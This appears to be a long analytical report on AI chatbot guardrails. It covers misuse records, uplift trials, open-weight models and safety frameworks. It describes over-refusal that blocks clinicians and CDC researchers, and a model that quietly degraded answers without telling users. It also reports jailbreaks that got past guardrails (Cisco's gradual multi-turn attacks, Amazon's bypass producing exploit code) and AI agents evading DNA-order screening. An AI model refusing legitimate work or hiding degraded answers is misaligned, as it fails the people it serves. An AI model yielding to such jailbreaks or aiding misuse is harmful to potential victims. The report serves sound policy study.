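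Meta's motive is harder to establish. Markey's office cites a survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, so a company has an obvious interest in appealing to them, but the leaked rules don't show that this interest influenced what Meta allowed. Lawyers, engineers and an ethicist approved those rules, which shows that such approval doesn't guarantee a sensible limit when all the reviewers work for the same company.

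The Grok images drew attention to X, and X's owner helped spread them at first. The company may have put attention before safety, or it may just not have tested its product. Only internal records could show whether anyone predicted the abuse and launched the feature anyway.

OpenAI had already banned the user before the Tumbler Ridge attack, so a desire for more usage does not explain well why it didn't alert the police. A needless police visit could bring the company complaints and bad publicity, while the harm from a missed attack would fall almost entirely on other people. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within hours and Grok's pictures within days, but only OpenAI's staff knew about the banned account and the decision not to report it. The company changed its rules for referring users to the police only after eight people had died.

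The lawsuits may change that calculation, because a large award would make a missed warning expensive for the company. British Columbia's lawsuit followed 37 others in the United States over the same shooting. But if courts penalise providers for missed attacks and not for needless referrals, providers will have good reason to report far too many people.

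## How much harm follows when a guardrail fails?

A chatbot that explains how to commit a crime has broken its provider's rules, but the explanation alone hurts nobody. The harm that follows depends on what the user could have done without it and on what could still stop them from hurting someone.

Uplift is the extra help a person gets from AI. To judge it, researchers have to compare the AI with search engines, textbooks, videos, experts and other AI models. A model gives little uplift by revealing a dangerous fact that any library holds, even if it should have withheld that fact. But it can give uplift without revealing anything secret, by picking the relevant facts out of thousands or by finding the mistake in a user's plan. GAO claimed that its attack plans gave this kind of uplift but did not measure it.

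Uplift can mean that someone succeeds more often, finishes sooner, or tries something they would otherwise have thought too difficult. Experiments are poor at detecting the third kind because the researchers tell the volunteers what to try.

### From an answer to an injury

Someone who wants to build a weapon needs more than instructions. They have to recognise which instructions are right, obtain materials and equipment, do the work competently, stay unnoticed and reach their victims. There are also defences besides the guardrail. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a relative may call the police. If an attack happens, doctors can still limit deaths.

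AI may weaken some of these defences too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median expert in a test of evading DNA-order screening.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of producing a workable plan and then a 5 per cent chance of completing the remaining steps. The overall chance of success is 1 per cent. If a chatbot doubled the chance of producing a workable plan, the overall chance would rise to 2 per cent. Even a perfect plan would raise it only to 5 per cent, because the later steps would be as hard as before. The total danger also depends on how many people try.

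Forecasters also expected harm to grow more slowly than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in laboratory work with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak.

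Many other harms take far fewer steps. A fraudulent message needs only a reader who believes it, and when Grok altered a photograph to undress someone and posted the result, the person was harmed as soon as the picture appeared. For a person in crisis, a single reply may matter. Outside defences therefore have the most time to work against weapons, which companies guard against most heavily, and the least time to work against everyday harms. Companies can still reasonably put their strongest guardrails around weapons, because one successful attack could kill a great many people.

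### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on uplift in physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

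The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a novice gains when that guardrail fails.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two rates would have been nearly equal.

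Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI cut the success rate by about a quarter, to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

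AI did seem to help people get started. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. AI helped much less on a task that required exact genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

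Participants with AI considered it less helpful by the eighth week than they had in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What the trial leaves open

AI may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore poor evidence against the possibility that AI doubled a small chance of success, though it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 who had them failed.

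Unlike a real attacker, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials illegally or join the separate tasks into one project. But they also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse, and a patient attacker might learn to use the models better.

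The result still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to one of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a research group that tests frontier models. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish the core tasks.

Those estimates are now out of date for another reason. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, including GPT-5, which participants had for only the last two weeks. By late 2026 the companies had replaced all of these models, and no comparable trial with the newer ones appears to have been published.

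Newer models have probably removed only some of the obstacles in the trial. Better models give wrong sequences less often, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which current frontier models accurately guided users through recovering a dangerous virus. Poor manual skill is harder to fix with text. This suggests that uplift has grown since 2025, though perhaps by less than the models' test scores have.

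*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. These tasks differ too much from the laboratory ones for a direct comparison, but the gap between the results is also a reason not to treat a good plan as a finished weapon.

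### Newer models and more capable users

Trained biologists may be more important to watch than novices. They can ask a model better questions and notice when the answer is wrong, so they could get more help from it.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model, without safeguards, could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. The public gets the same underlying model, with guardrails, under the name Fable 5.

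Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic was not fully confident that Mythos 5 can do this, but it applies the CB-1 protections anyway. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, between the two thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

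The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from disease. Two of three teams with a general biologist, each working with an AI expert and Mythos 5, beat all three teams that had a plant disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six teams is a very small sample, and they produced only a document. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. The model also made serious errors and sometimes continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not physically test any of the designs.

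These findings do not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested older models, less skilled users and hands-on laboratory work. But the findings rest largely on Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5. The company has commercial reasons to present the model as both powerful and safe enough to release, so it is hard to guess whether any bias would overstate or understate the risk.

The most capable attackers may not need to get past a guardrail. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing its parameters. Guardrails on biology probably matter most for people who have enough training to use a good answer but lack the means to steal the model.

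### The misuse that companies have found

Trials estimate what people could do with a model, while records of misuse show what some of them have tried.

The clearest case involving sophisticated attackers is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 and attributed to a group it labelled GTG-1002. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes it as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run mainly by AI, with Claude automating 80 to 90 per cent of the operations. That percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not the damage done. A group with enough staff might have done the same by hand, more slowly or against fewer targets. Even so, the attackers used a guarded commercial model for most of a real attack.

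Fraud leaves clearer evidence of victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating service, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. Staff and an automated chatbot used OpenAI's models to flirt with the men and press them to pay for a series of invented "tasks". OpenAI thinks the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Messages the scammers entered suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and criminals may exaggerate to their managers.

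It is harder to say how many of those people became victims because of the AI. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and OpenAI considers targeted social media advertisements a key reason this one reached people. In another scheme, fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate and polish messages. Good translation does help gangs by letting them work in languages they do not speak, but many other products also offer it.

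In one case from the same report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers, so one company's refusal did little to hinder it.

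Biological misuse is the most alarming category, but it has the thinnest evidence of harm. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July 2026, found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. According to Digital Trends, biology and terrorism experts who examined some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts.

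That is a serious guardrail failure, but neither account mentions an attack that followed from an answer. The hundreds of people involved are around one in a million of the more than 800 million weekly users, and some may have been curious or writing fiction. Instructions are also harder to carry out in a laboratory than to understand, and nearly all of the novices in the laboratory trial failed. According to The Decoder, it is an open question whether chatbots create new risk here or just make existing information easier to find. Poisons are a more immediate concern than epidemics, because poisoning one person generally takes less skill than producing a virus.

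All the company reports cover only the misuse that the company detected. OpenAI calls its study of accounts linked to China a "limited snapshot", based on a selection of the activity it had identified and banned. Skilled criminals who split their work among several services may never appear in these reports. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

The reports therefore give a minimum for how often people attempt misuse, but not for how much damage results. A provider can see what a user types but often can't see what the user does next, so its list may include plans that caused no harm and omit some that did.

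### Open-weight models as the alternative

When a closed model refuses a request, a determined user can switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The amount of harm that a guardrail on ChatGPT or Claude prevents therefore depends heavily on how capable the best open-weight model is.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, measured on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Two government studies followed on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. They are *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight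 models* gives a newer estimate for cyber security, from October. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, so comparing release dates gives the approximate lag.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
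| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber security | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ because they come from different tests, but all fall between four and seven months. None measures skill in biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities. The lag could also grow. In April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not assume that open-weight models will soon repeat them.

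A guardrail on a closed model mostly delays someone who is willing to switch to an open-weight model. If open-weight models are four months behind, a guardrail that holds from the day of release keeps that person from the new capability for about four months. If someone publishes a working jailbreak after one month, the public loses about three months of protection. A jailbreak published after six months adds little for this user, who can already get similar help from an open-weight model. Guardrails therefore matter most on the newest models, and they matter for longer in skills where open-weight models are weaker.

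The benefit lasts beyond four months because companies keep releasing better models. As long as their guardrails hold, people who want to misuse AI cannot use the capabilities gained in the most recent few months. That could be very valuable if the first model that can help build a weapon appears in those months.

How much a four-month delay helps depends on how defenders use it. A software company can fix many weaknesses in that time if it knows about them. Even so, Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Preparing for a new disease usually takes much longer than four months, so a short delay helps less there unless the next guardrail extends it.

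Not everyone will switch, either, because running a large model privately takes equipment and some skill. Price is less of a barrier, since a long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with a closed Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. People who want to run a model on an ordinary computer have to wait longer, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

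The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 and o3, which participants in the laboratory trial used, scored 150 and 147.3. The margins of error overlap and the index does not measure laboratory biology specifically, but anyone who downloads such a model can now get roughly the help those novices had, without a company guardrail. The modest uplift in the trial is some comfort about these open-weight models. It is much weaker evidence about what people could do with an unguarded Mythos 5.

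Open-weight models may also answer sensitive questions more readily, even before anyone alters them. GLM-5.2 answered such questions about biology more often and in more detail than the US models that CAISI tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Defenders use the same models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both arguments concern cyber security, and neither transfers easily to biology, because defenders cannot update human bodies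 the way they update software.

Companies can also use the existence of open-weight models as an excuse. Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning a biological weapon on paper. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither offers material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Both make that conclusion less certain, and comparing two AI models cannot by itself show how either compares with the internet.

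Comparing a new model with the best existing one is the right way to measure what its release adds, but it can hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model gives 10 per cent more uplift than the one before, and each developer calls that increase immaterial, uplift will still more than double after eight releases.

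## What do strict guardrails and restricted access cost?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost every question about biology. The company knew the block would affect many people with legitimate questions, but accepted this so that users in other fields could have the model sooner. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model, so someone who wanted a blood test explained could still get an answer.

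Anthropic loosened the block on 7 August, after rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it. In the company's own tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic expected the change to help students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

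Research of this kind is hard to separate from weapons work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A researcher can't avoid the block by describing such work more carefully, because the work includes the dangerous step.

### Who gets turned away

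Over-refusal mostly affects people who deal with dangerous subjects for ordinary reasons. Toxicologists, emergency doctors and network administrators routinely ask about poisons, overdoses and software flaws. A journalist may need to know whether a leaked weapon design could work. Other people ask about sex or drugs because they are too embarrassed to ask a doctor. If a chatbot won't tell someone whether a party drug is dangerous with their antidepressant, they may guess, so the refusal itself can cause harm.

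Honest users are also more likely than attackers to accept a refusal, so a pharmacist who asks once and gives up is easier to stop than an attacker who keeps trying. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco attacked 15 models from five companies, with success rates from 8 to 88 per cent. They got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually.

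In the most serious reported case of over-refusal, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends and The Next Web both describe the case, but they rely on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, so neither article independently confirms it.

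Neither article reports how long the researchers were held up, which Claude model they used or what anyone did about it. It is unclear whether the August update would have helped, since Fable 5 still blocked virology afterwards. It is also puzzling that the researchers were using Claude, because Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that the CDC's parent department had told its employees earlier in 2026 that they could no longer use it. The case is decent evidence that a guardrail against biological weapons can hinder people responding to an epidemic, but nobody has shown that the guardrail made this outbreak worse.

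In a similar but smaller complaint from May 2026, one user wrote in an online forum discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, that Claude answered questions about hantavirus itself but flagged the chat as soon as they asked about developing a vaccine.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often because this would block health researchers. Some ChatGPT users then received the step-by-step guides to poisons and biological weapons that the Journal uncovered. An Anthropic safety lead, by contrast, said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution" (Ynetnews, *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*). Both companies knew which error they were risking, and people outside the companies bore most of the consequences.

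### Why the published rates say little

Anthropic's 85 per cent figure is a relative fall, and the company did not publish the starting rate. The figure also includes every biology question that the system diverted, even any that were rightly diverted.

Even an exact refusal rate can mislead if it averages over all users, because it can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a provider refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests, or one in 2,000, and every refusal falls on a group of specialists who send 0.1 per cent of the requests. Those specialists have half their requests refused. It would be more useful to test harmless questions from toxicologists, nurses and security staff, and report the refusal rate for each group separately.

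Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic had published a similar average for Fable 5's limits on help with AI research, estimating that they would affect roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic told users when it switched them to a weaker model for biology and cyber security, but it weakened answers about AI research without telling them. It cited national security as one reason, because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries get more out of their own chips. By 11 June it had changed course after a backlash, according to Fortune (2026).

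The critics had a strong case against giving users deliberately poor answers without telling them. People who see a refusal can complain or try another product, but someone who doesn't know their answer was made worse won't report it and may conclude that their own idea was bad.

### The price of knowing who is asking

Providers could refuse fewer legitimate requests if they knew more about their users, but the users would have to give up some privacy.

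A provider has to keep conversations to detect a pattern that develops over several days, and its staff sometimes have to read them. ustack.app's *Claude Mythos*, an entry in a product directory, lists a 30-day retention requirement for Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the September model partly as a response to feedback on data retention, so some customers evidently objected to how Anthropic handled their data. Thirty days is a long time for a law firm or a hospital, whose clients and patients never agreed to let an AI company's reviewers read about them. A security team's questions can amount to a list of its unrepaired weaknesses, which would be useful to a thief.

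Age checks raise a similar problem. An adult whom OpenAI's system mistakes for a teenager may have to submit an image of their face to regain the service they had. Document checks are harder for people without documents, such as some refugees and many teenagers, and for people whose documents show a name they no longer use. Someone hiding from a violent partner may have a passport but not want it linked to questions about shelters. If providers required identification before discussing sensitive subjects, these people would be left with the most restricted version, although some of them badly need the answers.

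Checks on professional status also exclude some researchers. Anthropic's plan for research laboratories is open to principal investigators, or people of equivalent standing, at academic and non-profit institutions, and they can then add their staff. A self-employed scientist does not qualify, even with a harmless project. Researchers who do qualify still face the biology restrictions, since Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would have to use its less capable Opus models for now.

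### One model under two names

Anthropic staged access to this model by selling Fable 5 to the public and giving Mythos 5 only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of the public version, Fable 5, therefore depends on its guardrails. To strengthen them, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many cyber security requests that it considered probably harmless. With this "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. But the margin also interrupts legitimate work by programmers and security staff.

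### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Three days after the release, the US government restricted both versions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday 12 June, according to PBS. That day the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter placed both models under export controls covering every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department made the decision after the government tried and failed to get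 Anthropic to pause the release.

The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company said the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and contained no specific details of the security concern. The controls also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

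The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic found in its tests that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the Amazon researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The official who spoke to Axios described possible national security risks and said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

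Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, and its comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers reported, not everything their method might have produced. If the comparison is accurate, the government took a model away from all its users over help that was available elsewhere. The officials had some excuse for acting before they investigated. They had just learned that the guardrails could be bypassed on a model its own maker considered dangerous without them, and the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

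Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure, which might have justified a quick repair without a shutdown.

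To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that agency heads gradually approved the changes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did, so the episode continued to affect users after access returned.

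No one seems to have measured the harm from the 18-day suspension. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes one person who warned that a blunt restriction can slow the repair of software flaws and split teams that depend on workers from abroad. This is plausible, but customers still had Anthropic's other models, which would have reduced the harm for many of them.

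### Who chooses the privileged users

Before the suspension, Anthropic chose who received Mythos 5. Afterwards, according to Newsday, it restored access only to a group of US organisations that the federal government had approved, and said it was working with officials to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Defenders in other countries had to wait, however strong their case for access.

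By September Anthropic had two programmes for vetting users of the next version, Mythos 5.1. They are meant for people and organisations whose legitimate work is affected by the restrictions on cyber security or the life sciences. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to the cyber programme as an individual. The life sciences programme, which Anthropic has been developing with the US government, is by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs.

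OpenAI divides its users similarly. In September 2026 it gave a small group access to the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. It also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which Liu had already enrolled. The government has influenced OpenAI's choices too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

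There is a good argument for giving defenders early access to new models, because they can find and repair flaws in the months before attackers can download an open-weight model of similar ability. When the defender is a company whose software runs on millions of computers, one repair also protects people who don't have early access. In biology, such a short head start helps less, and the main reason to give vetted users access is that excluding them delays medicines and vaccines.

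But this arrangement also lets a private company decide which firms get a powerful tool before their competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all partners in Glasswing, already have large security teams. A small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, may need the help more and have much more trouble getting a company's attention. A provider could also favour its best customers or turn down a rival, and an outsider would struggle to prove it.

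Government approval puts a public authority in charge of the list but brings political risks. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to give the US military full access to Claude, which led to a standoff. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a White House official said the dispute had nothing to do with the suspension. Even if that is right, a company that needs officials to approve its customers has a reason to avoid quarrelling with them.

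Vetting also can't establish what a person will do with the model. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic banned accounts belonging to working scientists after linking them to the possible development of biological weapons. One project involved software to optimise the characteristics of toxins. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and did not claim that they intended harm. Scientists like these might well pass a credentials check, so a provider still has to monitor the people it has vetted. If they meant no harm, they lost their accounts over research they considered legitimate.

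## How do companies check their own guardrails, and can outsiders verify it?

Before a provider releases a frontier model, its staff test what the model can do, decide which safeguards it needs, and test those safeguards. The company's frontier safety framework sets out the procedure. Some of the results appear in a *system card*, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the provider publishes with the model. Outsiders can check parts of this work, but for most of it they need the company's permission.

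### From capability test to release

The procedure starts from a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain such thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1, for example, is the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 against CB-1 without safeguards, because an attacker who defeated the safeguards would have that version of the model.

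If a model reaches the threshold, or staff can't rule out that it has, the company adds the safeguards listed in its framework. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's safeguards include the classifiers that screen questions and answers. Staff then test the safeguards, for example by inviting people to attack them, and senior managers decide whether to release the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic organise that decision. Neither company needed an outsider's consent. OpenAI's staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which can also decide without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. At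 Anthropic, under the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it, along with the reports, with the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### What an outsider can check in a system card

The claims in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, vary considerably in how far outsiders can verify them.

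Anyone with an account can check how the public product behaves. GAO and the McGill team tested other models this way, and an outsider could do the same to see whether Fable 5 withholds dangerous answers about biology. But even a hundred refusals would not prove that the guardrails always hold. Uninvited testers may also lose their accounts before they finish.

Most people cannot check claims about how the model behaves without its guardrails. An outsider would need the teams' documents and the graders' scores to check the result of the crop-disease exercise. Repeating the exercise with more than six teams would be more useful, but they would need Mythos 5 itself to do it.

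Some evidence should not be public. Publishing the five teams' plans for a biological attack would let everyone check the experts' verdict, but also show attackers which gaps to fill. A government institute with security-cleared staff could read the plans instead.

The card's main conclusion is that Mythos 5 falls short of the higher threshold, CB-2. Outside reviewers could not settle this even with full access, because there is no agreed test for whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. They could judge whether the company's reasoning was sound, but honest reviewers might still disagree about the answer.

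### How the frameworks scored

A framework should let outsiders predict what a company will do and check afterwards whether it did. To test this, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

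Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its rivals would have reached 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall. The frameworks did best on how companies decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent.

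Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score for safeguards against misuse, at 40 per cent. The score rates their documents, which describe the safeguards in some detail for some levels of danger but give weak evidence that the safeguards are good enough. It is not the share of attacks that the guardrails stop.

None of the 12 frameworks showed that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient for its own thresholds. Six companies got the highest score on that point, 25 per cent, mostly for describing how they would test their safeguards. No framework set a measurable target, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Anthropic has published some success rates for attacks. For example, 4.4 per cent of software-generated attacks got past an early version of its classifiers. But unless the framework says what rate would be too high, nobody can tell whether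 4.4 per cent is acceptable under it.

The companies scored even lower on outside checks. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described a process for outsiders to verify their misuse safeguards, and both left it optional. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

These scores are based on documents, so a company with strong safeguards and a vague framework would look worse than it is. A company can also look better than it is by making commitments it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, another name for this kind of report, although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. The draft also included specific capability thresholds, which xAI dropped from the final version in August 2025, after Grok 4 had already exceeded the ones for cyber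 attacks.

The ranking also depends on judgement. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch rated Google DeepMind at 20 per cent and Meta at 5, while Stelling and colleagues scored them almost equally, partly because the two ratings used different evidence. The finding that every company fell well short is more reliable than the ranking, because a slightly more generous scorer would still have reached it.

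The companies have since rewritten much of what SaferAI scored. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

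The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+. By July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had raised Anthropic to B- and Meta to C-, and lowered Google DeepMind to C and xAI to D.

While frameworks became more detailed, every leading company except xAI also made its own less demanding. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

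### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment in its original form. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from a more ambitious list of safeguards that the company thinks the whole industry should adopt.

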